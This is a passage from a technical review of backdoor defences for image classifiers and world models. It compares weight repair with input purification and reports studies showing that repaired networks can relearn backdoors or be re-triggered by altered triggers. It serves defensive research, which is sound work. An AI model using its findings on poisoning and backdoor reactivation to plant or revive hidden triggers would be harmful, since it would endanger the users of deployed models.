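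The same method can give very different results against the same trigger. After Fine-Pruning, the patch attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 0.8% of the time in tests by Zhu and colleagues, 57.1% in those by Wei and colleagues and 100% in those by Iwahana and colleagues. All three used 10% poisoning and 5% clean data. A defender with one suspect network therefore can't assume that a published average applies to that network.

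### How much clean data, and from where

Ordinary fine-tuning generally works less well with fewer clean images. Against the input-aware trigger, Zhu and colleagues found that it left an attack success rate of 10.4% with 5,000 clean images, 65.9% with 2,500 and 69.5% with 500. FT-SAM stayed near 1% at all three sizes. For D3, reducing the clean set from 2,500 images to 500 raised the patch attack's success rate from 0.7% to 2.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.8% to 88.6%. LMR reduced the patch attack's success rate to around 0.5% with only 10 images, but its clean accuracy improved with more. The stronger methods therefore need clean images mainly to protect accuracy.

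Most of these experiments take their clean images from the same dataset as the training images, but someone who downloads a traffic-sign classifier may have only photographs from other cameras or countries. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) tests the effect of the data's source while keeping the clean set at 5% of the training set's size. It uses held-out images from the original dataset as the best case and compares them with synthetic images and with images that mimic different lighting.

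Wei and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 networks without real data, using 2,500 images that a diffusion model had generated to resemble the dataset. Attack success was 1.1% for the patch, 0.2% for the blended trigger and 0.04% for the warp, and clean accuracy was at most half a point lower than with real images. This is encouraging for defenders who have a good generator for the right domain, but it is an easy case because the images closely matched the training distribution. If the images were unlike those the network has to classify, the network would adapt to the wrong kind of picture and could lose accuracy, as SampDetox did through a similar mismatch when its diffusion model was unsuitable.

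The images must also be free of the trigger, or the repair will train the backdoor into the model again. Generated images offer some protection, as long as the generator's training data were clean.

### When repair becomes cheaper than purification

In *Neural Polarizer* (2023), Zhu, Wei and colleagues timed several repairs with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images on a single consumer GPU. Their method inserts one small linear layer into the network and trains only that layer to filter out the trigger's effect. I-BAU trains the whole network to resist perturbations that work on many images at once.

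If a repair takes T seconds and purification adds t seconds to each image, purification costs N·t for N images. The two costs are equal at

N = T / t.

Classifying each image takes the same time with either defence, so it cancels out of the comparison. The last column uses about 1.4 seconds per small image, the time Ahlers and colleagues measured for ZIP.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Break-even with ZIP on CIFAR-10 |
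|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Polarizer | 55 s | 332 s | 39 images |
| I-BAU | 57 s | 887 s | 41 images |
| ANP | 59 s | 1,692 s | 42 images |
| NAD | 74 s | 351 s | 53 images |
| Neural Cleanse | 896 s | 42,512 s | 640 images |
| Fine-Pruning | 1,169 s | 3,357 s | 835 images |

NAD repairs the model in 74.39 seconds, which is about as long as it takes to purify 53 images at 1.4 seconds each. A service that classifies a million images would spend about 16 days of GPU time on purification, or just over a minute on the repair. Neural Cleanse takes almost 12 hours on Tiny ImageNet because it searches for a possible trigger for each of the 200 classes.

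The two times come from different hardware, since Ahlers and colleagues ran ZIP on a data-centre GPU. Even if this made the comparison wrong by a factor of ten, NAD would still break even at about 530 images. A faster purifier makes more difference, as NAD breaks even at about 1,060 images against the 0.07 seconds that Yang, Jia and colleagues measured for SampDetox with shortened sampling. Training length also matters, because the Neural Polarizer was timed over 50 epochs and I-BAU over only five.

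D3 has no comparable figure in seconds. Its running time was measured only relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and it was faster than most of the other repairs. Computing the distance for one layer adds very little work to each training step, so D3 should take about as long as fine-tuning for the same number of epochs.

GPU time doesn't include the work of preparing clean data, which may take the most time. If a person needs five seconds to label an image, 2,500 images take about three and a half hours, and the break-even point for NAD rises from 53 images to almost 9,000. A defender who receives a new version of the network every week would have to repeat the computation each time, but could reuse the labelled images.

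After most repairs, the network runs at its original speed, because fine-tuning changes the values of the weights without adding any. Pruning can make it slightly faster if the software skips the deleted units. The Neural Polarizer is an exception because its extra layer stays in the network, but that small layer needs far less computation than a diffusion model. With the Neural Polarizer, the average attack success rate over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 was 1.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.8%.

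Only someone who can change the weights can get these savings. A customer of a black-box service has to purify each input or rely on the provider to repair the model.

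## What remains in a repaired model

In the break-even calculation, a repair counts as finished once the original trigger stops working. Research since 2024 gives reasons to doubt this, because a repaired network can pass the usual test and still relearn its backdoor from a handful of images, or lose a quarter of its accuracy on one class.

### Retraining a repaired network

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored networks and then trained them briefly on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. A clean network learns almost nothing from so few triggered images, so if the attack quickly returns, part of the backdoor must have remained in the repaired network.

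They tested their own earlier method, FST, along with ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to resist it. For comparison they used "exact purification", an ideal case where the defender has the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with their true labels. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. PAM is the repair they propose.

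| Network | Average before retraining | Patch, after | Blended, after | Sample-specific, after | Clean-label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
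| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100.0% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Of the five existing repairs, FST had the lowest attack success rate before retraining but the second highest afterwards, so the usual measure, taken before retraining, does not reliably predict how long a repair will last. The backdoor did not always return. After retraining, the patch attack's success rate reached only 17.9% in a 50-layer network repaired with I-BAU, and the blended attack with 1% poisoning stayed at 0.8% in a model repaired with ANP.

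An attacker who can influence later training could also plant a new backdoor, so what remains of the old one mainly makes the attack easier. This matters to a company that repairs a downloaded network and then trains it further on images from the internet.

Min and colleagues also considered an attacker who cannot change the weights. They computed small changes to triggered images that imitate the effect of retraining. These changes raised attack success on repaired networks by 66.1 points on average and had little effect on clean networks, partly because the researchers added a penalty after their first version fooled clean networks too. Changes computed for one repair succeeded 32.1% of the time on average against the others, which is a better estimate of the success rate for an attacker who does not know which repair the defender used.

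### Why the backdoor comes back

Min and colleagues tested networks whose weights lie on the straight line between those of the backdoored and repaired networks, as Wei and colleagues did for D3. For ordinary repairs, attack success rose above 20% in the half of the line nearer the backdoored network. After exact purification, it stayed low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. They conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early, at a point where a little more training can restore the backdoor.

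The backdoors returned after FST, so moving the last layer a long way is not enough to remove them. D3 has a similar objective and may share this weakness, but the study did not include it.

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) makes the repair continue for longer. It minimises

L(W + ρ·(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖)

on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with true labels. Here W₀ is the backdoored network. Each step computes the gradient at a point a distance ρ back towards the backdoored network, where the trigger works better, and uses it to update the current weights W. The network therefore keeps learning to resist the trigger after the attack has already stopped working at W.

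After retraining, the average attack success rate with PAM was 4.6%, and clean accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 94.6% for the original backdoored networks. The highest attack success rate in any test was 14.3%, for a sample-specific trigger on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who does not know the attack could not set ρ this way. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ by its effect on clean accuracy, and found that results changed little once ρ was above 0.3.

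PAM also depends on the reconstructed trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026; not the group behind FT-SAM) argue that this limits PAM against attacks with low orthogonality or linearity, because BTI-DBF reconstructs their triggers poorly. They define complete removal as the absence of any backdoor effect and clean accuracy comparable to a clean network's. They argue that a repair can approach this only by changing what the network learned about the trigger without affecting the clean task. This is hardest for attacks such as the composite trigger, where the trigger and the clean task share features.

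*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on a model that describes images. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, training on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after a repair that removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. The comparison does not include a clean model, so it is unclear whether the repaired model relearns the backdoor as slowly as a clean model would learn it.

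### Altered triggers

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the backdoor inside repaired networks. They selected the neurons with a high trigger-activated change in the backdoored network and compared their activations on triggered images across networks. In one layer, let S_R be the similarity between the repaired network and the backdoored one, and S_C the similarity between a clean network and the backdoored one. The backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

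(S_R − S_C) / (1 − S_C).

The score is 0 for a clean network and 1 for the backdoored network before repair. If S_C is 0.3 and S_R is 0.8, the layer scores 0.71.

The coefficient stayed high in many networks whose attack success rate was close to zero. It was lower after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and especially high after FST. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST mainly cuts the connection at the last layer, while the earlier layers still respond to the trigger.

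They then searched for one small change to the trigger, the same for every image, that would make it work again. Across six repairs and seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate rose by 76.9 percentage points for an attacker who could read the weights and by 43.0 points for one who could only query the network. These averages include cases where the repair had never worked, such as the four attacks that Neural Cleanse left intact. For the four strongest repairs (I-BAU, FT-SAM, SAU and FST), the average success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2% with access to the weights and to 58.5% with queries alone.

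The same search also works on networks that never had a backdoor:

| Networks | Weights known: clean | Weights known: repaired | Queries only: clean | Queries only: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 18 layers | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| German traffic signs, 18 layers | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

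On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, a query-only attacker did only 3 points better against repaired networks than against clean ones. Most of the backdoor's apparent return there is therefore due to the ordinary vulnerability of image classifiers to adversarial changes. The evidence of a remaining backdoor is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the gaps between repaired and clean networks were 31 and 27 points.

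Changes computed on some repaired networks also worked on others, with averages between 70% and 99%. But for every attack, the FT-SAM figures in that test are identical to the I-BAU figures in the test with known weights, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that future repairs should lower the existence coefficient as well as attack success. A defender cannot optimise the coefficient directly, because computing it requires triggered images and a clean copy of the network.

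The two 2024 studies support a distinction between suppressing a backdoor and erasing it. A suppressed backdoor no longer responds to the original trigger, which is enough to stop an attacker who has only a printed sticker. If the backdoor were erased, the network would relearn the attack no faster than a clean one and be no easier to fool with an altered trigger. Exact purification nearly met the relearning condition, so erasing a backdoor seems possible for a defender who has the trigger, though it is harder without it.

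### Accuracy lost in individual classes

Repair can also damage the ordinary task in ways that average accuracy hides. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measure the loss for each class c as

D_c = max(0, A_c(before) − A_c(after)),

where A_c is accuracy on clean images of that class. If a class does not get worse, its loss is zero. The change in overall accuracy is instead

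ΔA = Σ_c w_c · [A_c(after) − A_c(before)],

where w_c is the share of test images in class c. With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, and a similar gain in another class cancels it completely.

Both effects appear when D3 repairs a network with an input-aware backdoor on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. Attack success fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points. In three repetitions, however, the class with the largest loss of accuracy lost between 24 and 26 points. The 20 classes with the largest losses lost 11.1 points on average, so the other 80 must have gained an average of roughly 3.7 points to produce the overall rise.

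Song and colleagues tested six repairs with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. For each repair, they chose the version with the highest overall clean accuracy among those with attack success of 10% or less. The table shows the CIFAR-100 results, in percentage points. No version of fine-tuning or NAD met the 10% limit against the input-aware attack.

| Repair | Patch: overall change | Patch: worst class | Warp: overall change | Warp: worst class | Input-aware: overall change | Input-aware: worst class |
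|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.6 | −13.7 | +2.0 | −9.0 | – | – |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.6 | −16.0 | −1.1 | −15.7 | +5.2 | −9.7 |
| NAD | −9.0 | −30.3 | −3.1 | −19.0 | – | – |
| ANP | −1.9 | −52.0 | +2.2 | −16.7 | +0.2 | −11.3 |
| I-BAU | −4.6 | −29.0 | −1.5 | −24.5 | −0.7 | −29.5 |
| D3 | −7.7 | −29.7 | −7.1 | −25.7 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

D3 also loses more overall accuracy here than in the CIFAR-10 tests by Wei and colleagues. The clean set has the same number of images but ten times as many classes, which leaves about 25 images per class.

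Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, the worst-hit class lost at least 10 points of accuracy in 28 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair. Some class lost that much in 13 of the 27 combinations where overall accuracy held steady or rose. On traffic signs with the input-aware attack, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but one class lost 25.2 points, which would be a serious new fault if that class were the stop sign.

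A defender cannot easily predict which class a repair will harm. In 36 of the 48 combinations, the attacker's target class was not the worst-hit class in any repetition, although it was the class that lost 52 points after ANP. Different repairs also harmed different classes. Song and colleagues compared the sets of badly affected classes for each pair of repairs, and the median overlap (the number of classes in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.22.

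Some of these losses may be chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the largest of 100 noisy differences will look bad even if the repair does no systematic harm. The benchmark includes only backdoored networks, so it does not show how much fine-tuning a clean network would shift class accuracy. The D3 result is harder to attribute to chance because a loss of about the same size appeared in all three repetitions. A defender with enough labelled images can check for such losses by testing every class before and after the repair.

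### World models that still fail

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in world models, which predict how a scene will change after each possible action. A separate controller uses these predictions to decide what to do. In their attack, the attacker publishes a backdoored world model, and a user builds a controller on it with clean data. When the trigger appears, the model's predictions lead the controller towards an action the attacker chose.

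They measured how closely the controller's action a matched the attacker's action a* by the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(a, a*) = (a · a*) / (‖a‖·‖a*‖),

and counted a step as hijacked when this exceeded 0.8. The table shows results for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. The percentages after ANP are the shares of hidden units it pruned.

| Repair | Task success without trigger | Task success with trigger | Hijacked steps |
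|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 10.6% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 81% | 8% | 39.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 82% | 7% | 38.7% |
| NAD | 67% | 5% | 27.2% |
| ANP, 10% | 80% | 3% | 86.3% |
| ANP, 80% | 32% | 16% | 23.1% |

Fine-tuning cut the share of hijacked steps by more than half, but the arm still failed at least nine times in ten when the trigger was present. The attacker lost precise control over the arm but could still disable it. Measuring only the hijacked steps would repeat the mistake of judging the hypothetical Defence A by attack success alone.

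Riaño and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated walking robot, whose controller learns from imagined experience inside the world model. After ANP pruned 20% of the units, the trigger no longer hijacked any steps, but the robot scored 22 with the trigger and 920 without it. Ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD did not weaken the hijack at all. Much more aggressive fine-tuning removed the trigger's effect, but the robot then scored about 650 with the trigger and 670 without it.

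Without the backdoor, the trigger had little effect on the robot. A clean world model given the same moderate fine-tuning scored 955 with the trigger and 957 without it. Riaño and colleagues argue that the trigger moves the backdoored model's internal state into a region that clean images never reach, so fine-tuning on clean images does not correct the predictions there. The unused feature in the three-feature linear classifier is a simple case of the same problem.

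### Tests that most papers leave out

The review by Abad and colleagues shows that researchers rarely look for problems like these. Of the 183 papers it covered, only about 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. Around 5% reported running time, and nine papers reported how well the attacks were hidden. Most did not discuss what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor. About 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and roughly 20% on ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class dataset.

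Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences at their default settings. On CIFAR-100 networks with no backdoor, average clean accuracy was 39.6% after I-BAU, 68.3% after NAD and 82.4% with another defence, BadExpert. Repairing a harmless network as a precaution can therefore do real damage. On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU and NAD both severely reduced clean accuracy. Only Metasift worked well at that scale, but it selects clean data before training, so it cannot help someone who has only a finished network. Tuning the settings might have improved these results.

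One experiment, with a patch trigger on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% poisoning, was repeated ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. With this much variation, a single run can make an unreliable repair look excellent, which may be one reason published results for Fine-Pruning disagree so widely.

The review recommends repeating runs, testing against adaptive attackers, reporting running times and testing on clean models. It does not recommend retraining a repaired network or reporting accuracy by class, so a paper could follow all its guidelines and still miss the failures found by Min and colleagues and by Song and colleagues.

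### Which problems input purification avoids

A filter leaves the weights alone, so it cannot cause the lasting changes that Song and colleagues measured. If it harms one class, the defender can replace it or switch it off and still have the original network. Later training on a few triggered images also matters less, because the backdoor was already at full strength and a filter that removes the trigger from the image still works.

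A system that only purifies inputs has no other defence if a trigger gets through the filter, whereas a repaired network may resist a trigger that reaches it unchanged. Attackers can also adapt triggers to survive a filter, much as Zhu, Liang and Wu adapted them to a repaired network. Composite triggers already often survive SampDetox.

Zhu, Liang and Wu tried a very simple filter in front of repaired networks. It added random noise to every query to disrupt the search for an altered trigger. The strongest noise cut clean accuracy to 67–70% and still left attack success at 57–75%. A diffusion model might do better because it also removes the noise, but they did not test one.

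Filters, like repair, can lower accuracy on individual classes in ways that average clean accuracy conceals. The formula for D_c still applies if "after" means the accuracy of f(P(x)). BDMAE's losses on ImageNet were probably uneven across classes, since some classes are easier to confuse than others.

Purification is attractive for robots because a controller has to act at every step and cannot simply reject a suspicious input. Riaño and colleagues found that a version of STRIP could detect a patch perfectly, but detection alone does not give the controller a usable input. A filter that restored the scene would provide one. The team did not test such a filter, and speed would be an obstacle for a robot that has to choose an action many times a second.

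## Defences that combine the two: TTBD, CETF, REFINE and FIRE

In the retraining tests by Min and colleagues, the most durable repair was the ideal one, where the defender already had the real trigger. Defenders rarely have the trigger before a model is deployed, but they may obtain it afterwards. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* that an attacker has to send triggered images to the model to activate the backdoor. A deployed system can therefore collect examples of the trigger from its own inputs.

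TTBD and CETF use triggered images to repair the model, and FIRE uses them to correct the model's internal activations. REFINE needs no triggered images. It trains a filter for one particular model and changes which class each of that model's labels stands for.

### TTBD: repair from a batch of live inputs

Guan, Liang and He (2024), in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, object that purification slows every classification and depends on a pretrained autoencoder. The second objection applies to BDMAE, which they cite, but not to simple transformations such as blurring. Their method, Test-Time Backdoor Defense (TTBD), repairs the model once, using 100 unlabelled images, about ten of which contain the trigger. The defender needs the model's weights but no clean reference data.

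TTBD first has to work out which images contain the trigger. For each image in the batch, its detector prunes neurons that the image activates strongly, runs the pruned network on the whole batch, and computes the prediction change score

PCS = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ŷ′ᵢ ≠ ŷᵢ],

where ŷᵢ is the original network's label for image i and ŷ′ᵢ is the pruned network's label. Pruning disturbs some ordinary classifications whichever image guides it. If the guiding image contains the trigger, pruning also removes neurons that carry the backdoor, so the other triggered images lose the target label too. Suppose that pruning always changes the labels of 8 clean images out of 90. A clean guiding image then scores 0.08, while a triggered one can score up to 0.18. TTBD treats the six highest-scoring images as triggered.

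The next step is to find the neurons responsible. TTBD uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among the contributors. For neuron i it is

φᵢ = average over random orders of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where the neurons are removed one by one, S is the set still in place after neuron i has gone, and V measures the network's performance. Suppose two neurons can each activate the backdoor alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so a test of single neurons would clear both. In half of all orders, however, a given neuron is the second to go, and its removal stops the attack. Each neuron therefore gets a Shapley value of one half.

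TTBD estimates two such values from 40 random orders. For the first, V is the attack success rate on the six suspicious images. For the second, V is accuracy on the whole batch, measured against the original network's predictions because the true labels are missing. For accuracy, TTBD averages the absolute size of each change, since the changes from a neuron that helps in some orders and hurts in others could otherwise cancel out and make it look safe to remove. It prunes the neurons that matter most to the attack and least to accuracy.

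The table shows averages over five to seven attacks. The CIFAR-100 and DenseNet161 results come from the supplement by Guan and colleagues.

| Network and images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 89.7% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 2.6% | 89.9% | 87.6% |
| DenseNet161, CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 3.5% | 83.6% | 80.0% |
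| 18 layers, CIFAR-100 | 91.5% | 1.9% | 67.8% | 65.2% |
| 18 layers, Tiny ImageNet | 99.0% | 2.1% | 54.3% | 50.1% |

On the first of these networks, Fine-Pruning left an average attack success rate of 66.1% and ANP left 12.7%, although both had clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Real triggers were also more useful than reconstructed ones. Shapley Pruning, an earlier method that applies the same kind of neuron ranking to a reconstructed trigger, left the blended attack with a success rate of 95.5%, compared with 2.2% for TTBD. TTBD lowers clean accuracy by two to four points because it has no clean images for fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues expect that a defender with some clean images could recover the lost accuracy.

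TTBD depends on detecting the images that contain triggers. TeCo, a detector by Liu, Li and colleagues, checks whether an image's label is equally robust to different kinds of corruption. When Guan and colleagues replaced their detector with TeCo, the average attack success rate was 1.6% on the 18-layer network but 65.6% on VGG19, where TeCo did no better than chance. Choosing images at random left an attack success rate of 65.2% on the 18-layer network and cut clean accuracy by 8.6 points. This suggests that TTBD could prune useful neurons when nobody is attacking the system, because it always picks its six highest-scoring images, even from a batch without triggers.

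An attacker can also put the trigger in only a few images. Guan and colleagues tested a case in which only 1% of the images contained it and some batches had none. They pooled 20 batches and used both detectors, which cut the average attack success rate to 5.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 84.5%.

The paper gives no running times. Detection alone requires at least one pruned network for each of the 100 images, and each network must classify the whole batch, for a total of at least 10,000 classifications. These take seconds for small images on a GPU, and the Shapley estimates add many more. Until the repair is finished, the model is unprotected, so the attacks that supply the triggers succeed unless the system can delay its answers. After the repair, classification needs no extra computation. The tests also omit recovered accuracy.

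### CETF: cutting out the trigger and training against it

In *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) present TTBD, which uses a method called CETF (CAM-focus Evolutionary Trigger Filter) to search each incoming image for a rectangle that works as a trigger. TTBD uses any such rectangle it finds to repair the model, but never isolates the trigger from the images that contain it.

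CETF starts with the same GradCAM heatmap as Februus. Because the heatmap may cover only part of the trigger, CETF uses the highlighted region only as a starting area, where it places 40 random rectangles. Four numbers describe each rectangle u: the position of its corner (two numbers), its height and its width. In every generation, CETF creates a variant of each rectangle,

v = u + 0.3 · (u₁ − u₂),

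where u₁ and u₂ are two other rectangles chosen at random. It then builds a rival by taking each of the four numbers from either u or v with equal probability. Whichever of u and its rival has the higher fitness survives, where

fitness = 1000 · flag + 1000 · flips − s² / S.

The value of flag is 1 if covering the rectangle with the image's average colour changes the classifier's label, and 0 otherwise. The value of flips is the share of ten clean images that receive the suspect image's label when CETF pastes the rectangle onto them. The last term penalises larger rectangles, where s is the area of the rectangle and S is the area of the image.

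For a face image of 160 by 160 pixels, S is 25,600. A 40-by-40 rectangle that exactly covers a working trigger has a penalty of 100 and a fitness of 1000 + 1000 − 100 = 1900. An 80-by-80 rectangle over a clean face has a penalty of 1600. Covering that area changes the label, but pasting it onto other photographs changes perhaps two labels in ten, so its fitness is 1000 + 200 − 1600 = −400. CETF treats an image as clean if its best rectangle scores below zero. Otherwise it pastes the rectangle onto a set of clean images and reports a trigger if the model gives more than half of them the suspect label.

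The penalty is much weaker on small images. A rectangle covering a quarter of the picture incurs a penalty of 1600 points at this size but only 64 points on a 32 by 32 pixel traffic sign, so the search there relies mostly on the pasting test. This did not cause trouble in practice, as clean accuracy on traffic signs stayed at 99.97%.

The pasting test also solves TRIM's problem with two triggers in one image. Covering one of them leaves flag at 0, but either trigger still works when pasted onto another picture, so its rectangle scores close to 1000. The attack success rate after CETF was 0% with two or three triggers in each face image, and 0.4% with triggers of random size.

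Scoring one rectangle takes 11 classifier calls, one with the rectangle covered and ten with it pasted elsewhere. A generation of 40 rectangles therefore takes 440 calls, and the limit of 100 generations allows about 44,000 per image. In one example the search finished after 11 generations, or roughly 5,300 calls including the starting rectangles, whereas BDMAE makes 47. A smaller search is less reliable. With ten rectangles instead of 40, the attack success rate on traffic signs rose from 0% to 15.5%. Zhou and colleagues do not report how long the search takes, and it has to run on every image until the model is repaired.

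### CETF's repair

For the repair, Zhou and colleagues paste the extracted trigger onto two clean images from each class, keep the true labels, and fine-tune the network for three epochs. They also tried changing only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature using a stored mean and variance. "BN-unlearning" trains the adjustable weights in those layers. "BN-cleaning" only updates the stored statistics,

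μ_new = (1 − λ)·μ_old + λ·μ_batch,

and does the same for the variance. It needs no labels, because the update comes from running the triggered images through the network. The table multiplies the measured time per epoch by three.

| Repair | Needs labels | ResNet-20, traffic signs | MobileNet, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Yes | 0.56 s | 7.5 s |
| BN-unlearning | Yes | 0.46 s | 5.6 s |
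| BN-cleaning | No | 0.15 s | 5.3 s |

The repair uses 86 images for 43 classes of traffic sign and 1,052 images for 526 people. The repair times don't include the search for the trigger, which may well take longer than the repair.

Zhou and colleagues tested patch triggers on three networks. With CETF as a filter and no repair, the attack success rate was 0% on two of them and 0.7% on the third. Fine-tuning the whole network brought the rate to 0% on all three. Clean accuracy on MobileNet rose from 93.3% to 96.2%, which they attribute to removing the backdoor, though the extra labelled faces may also have helped. As with TTBD, there are no figures for recovered accuracy.

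Because the repair uses a real trigger, it closely resembles exact purification. It may therefore survive retraining better than repairs that use a reconstructed trigger, but nobody has tested this on these networks.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that backdoors are hidden in the batch normalisation layers. This can't be true in general, because their attack also succeeded every time on VGG16, one of their three networks, which has no such layers. Changing these layers can disable a backdoor even if the network stores it elsewhere, much as D3 can disable one by changing the last layer.

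Zhou and colleagues tested only CETF's repair step against image-wide triggers. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the success rate of blended, warp, stripe and input-aware attacks to 0%, but they generated the triggered images themselves, so CETF did not have to find the triggers. Its search for one small rectangle is poorly suited to finding a warp or a faint overlay, so a defender facing such an attack would probably have no triggered images to train on.

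### REFINE: a filter that works with new labels

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that filters that redraw the whole image face an unavoidable conflict as long as the classifier's labels keep their meaning. The filter cannot identify which features belong to a trigger, so it has to alter all of them while preserving whatever the classifier uses to recognise, say, a cat. Small changes may leave the trigger working, but large ones may make the cat unrecognisable to the classifier.

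They demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and two existing filters, BDMAE and one that shrinks the image and pads its border. Attack success and clean accuracy fell together as they increased the padding or the share of the image that BDMAE masks.

They also prove a limit on what a filter T can do to the predictions of a network F:

E‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃).

K is the number of classes, and μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the network's final features before and after filtering. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that points from one distribution must move to match the other. The constant α measures how strongly a filtered image depends on its original. If the features hardly change, the left side must be small, so the triggered images mostly keep the target label.

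The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not show that larger changes in the features will remove a trigger. The limit can also be very loose. If there are n equally likely images and the filter keeps them distinct, α equals n, so for a large dataset the limit rules out almost nothing. The argument therefore has to rely mostly on the experiments.

REFINE avoids the conflict by changing what the labels mean. Its output is

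y = M(f(T(x))),

where f is the unchanged classifier, T is a trainable autoencoder and M is a fixed, randomly chosen reassignment of labels in which no label keeps its old meaning. In one example, the classifier's "airplane" means cat, its "automobile" means deer and its "ship" means airplane. T therefore has to turn a photograph of a cat into an image that the classifier calls an airplane.

The new labels rule out copying the input, which is the easiest solution for a filter. Under the old labels, a copy would preserve clean accuracy, but it would also preserve the trigger. Under the new labels, an unchanged image of a cat would be misclassified. T no longer has to keep anything that looks like a cat, so it can change the image drastically, and the filtered images contain nothing a person would recognise.

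To train T, the defender runs unlabelled clean images through the original classifier and uses its predictions as labels. T learns to make the complete system reproduce those predictions. A second term in the loss pulls filtered images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but the defender needs white-box access to compute gradients through them.

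The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where the attacks succeeded at least 95.9% of the time without a defence. The rotation attack uses the rotation of the whole image by a particular angle as its trigger.

| Trigger | BDMAE | ZIP | REFINE | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy with REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3.2% | 19.1% | 0.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| Blended | 84.8% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
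| Warp | 99.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Rotation | 100% | 98.9% | 1.2% | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Clean-label | 4.6% | 90.1% | 0.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

On 50 ImageNet classes, REFINE kept every attack's success rate at or below 2.7%. Clean accuracy rose slightly for three of the seven networks and fell for the other four, by up to 4.5 percentage points.

### Why REFINE needs a measure of recovered accuracy

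REFINE's attack success rates are hard to interpret, because the new labels lower them even if the filter fails. Suppose the target label is "automobile" and the filter fails to remove the trigger. The classifier outputs "automobile", and M in the example above changes this to "deer". This does not count as a successful attack, although the image is still misclassified. An attacker who saw the final labels could learn that the trigger now produces "deer" and exploit that.

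Chen and colleagues do not report recovered accuracy, which would settle the matter. Their test of the relabelling has the same problem. With relabelling, the patch attack's success rate fell from 70.8% to 0.7%, and the warp's from 99.5% to 0.9%. The filter may have become much better at destroying triggers, or the surviving triggers may have produced a different wrong label. A plot of the network's features for one class gives some evidence of real recovery for the patch, since filtered images with the trigger are mixed in with filtered clean images.

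### What REFINE costs

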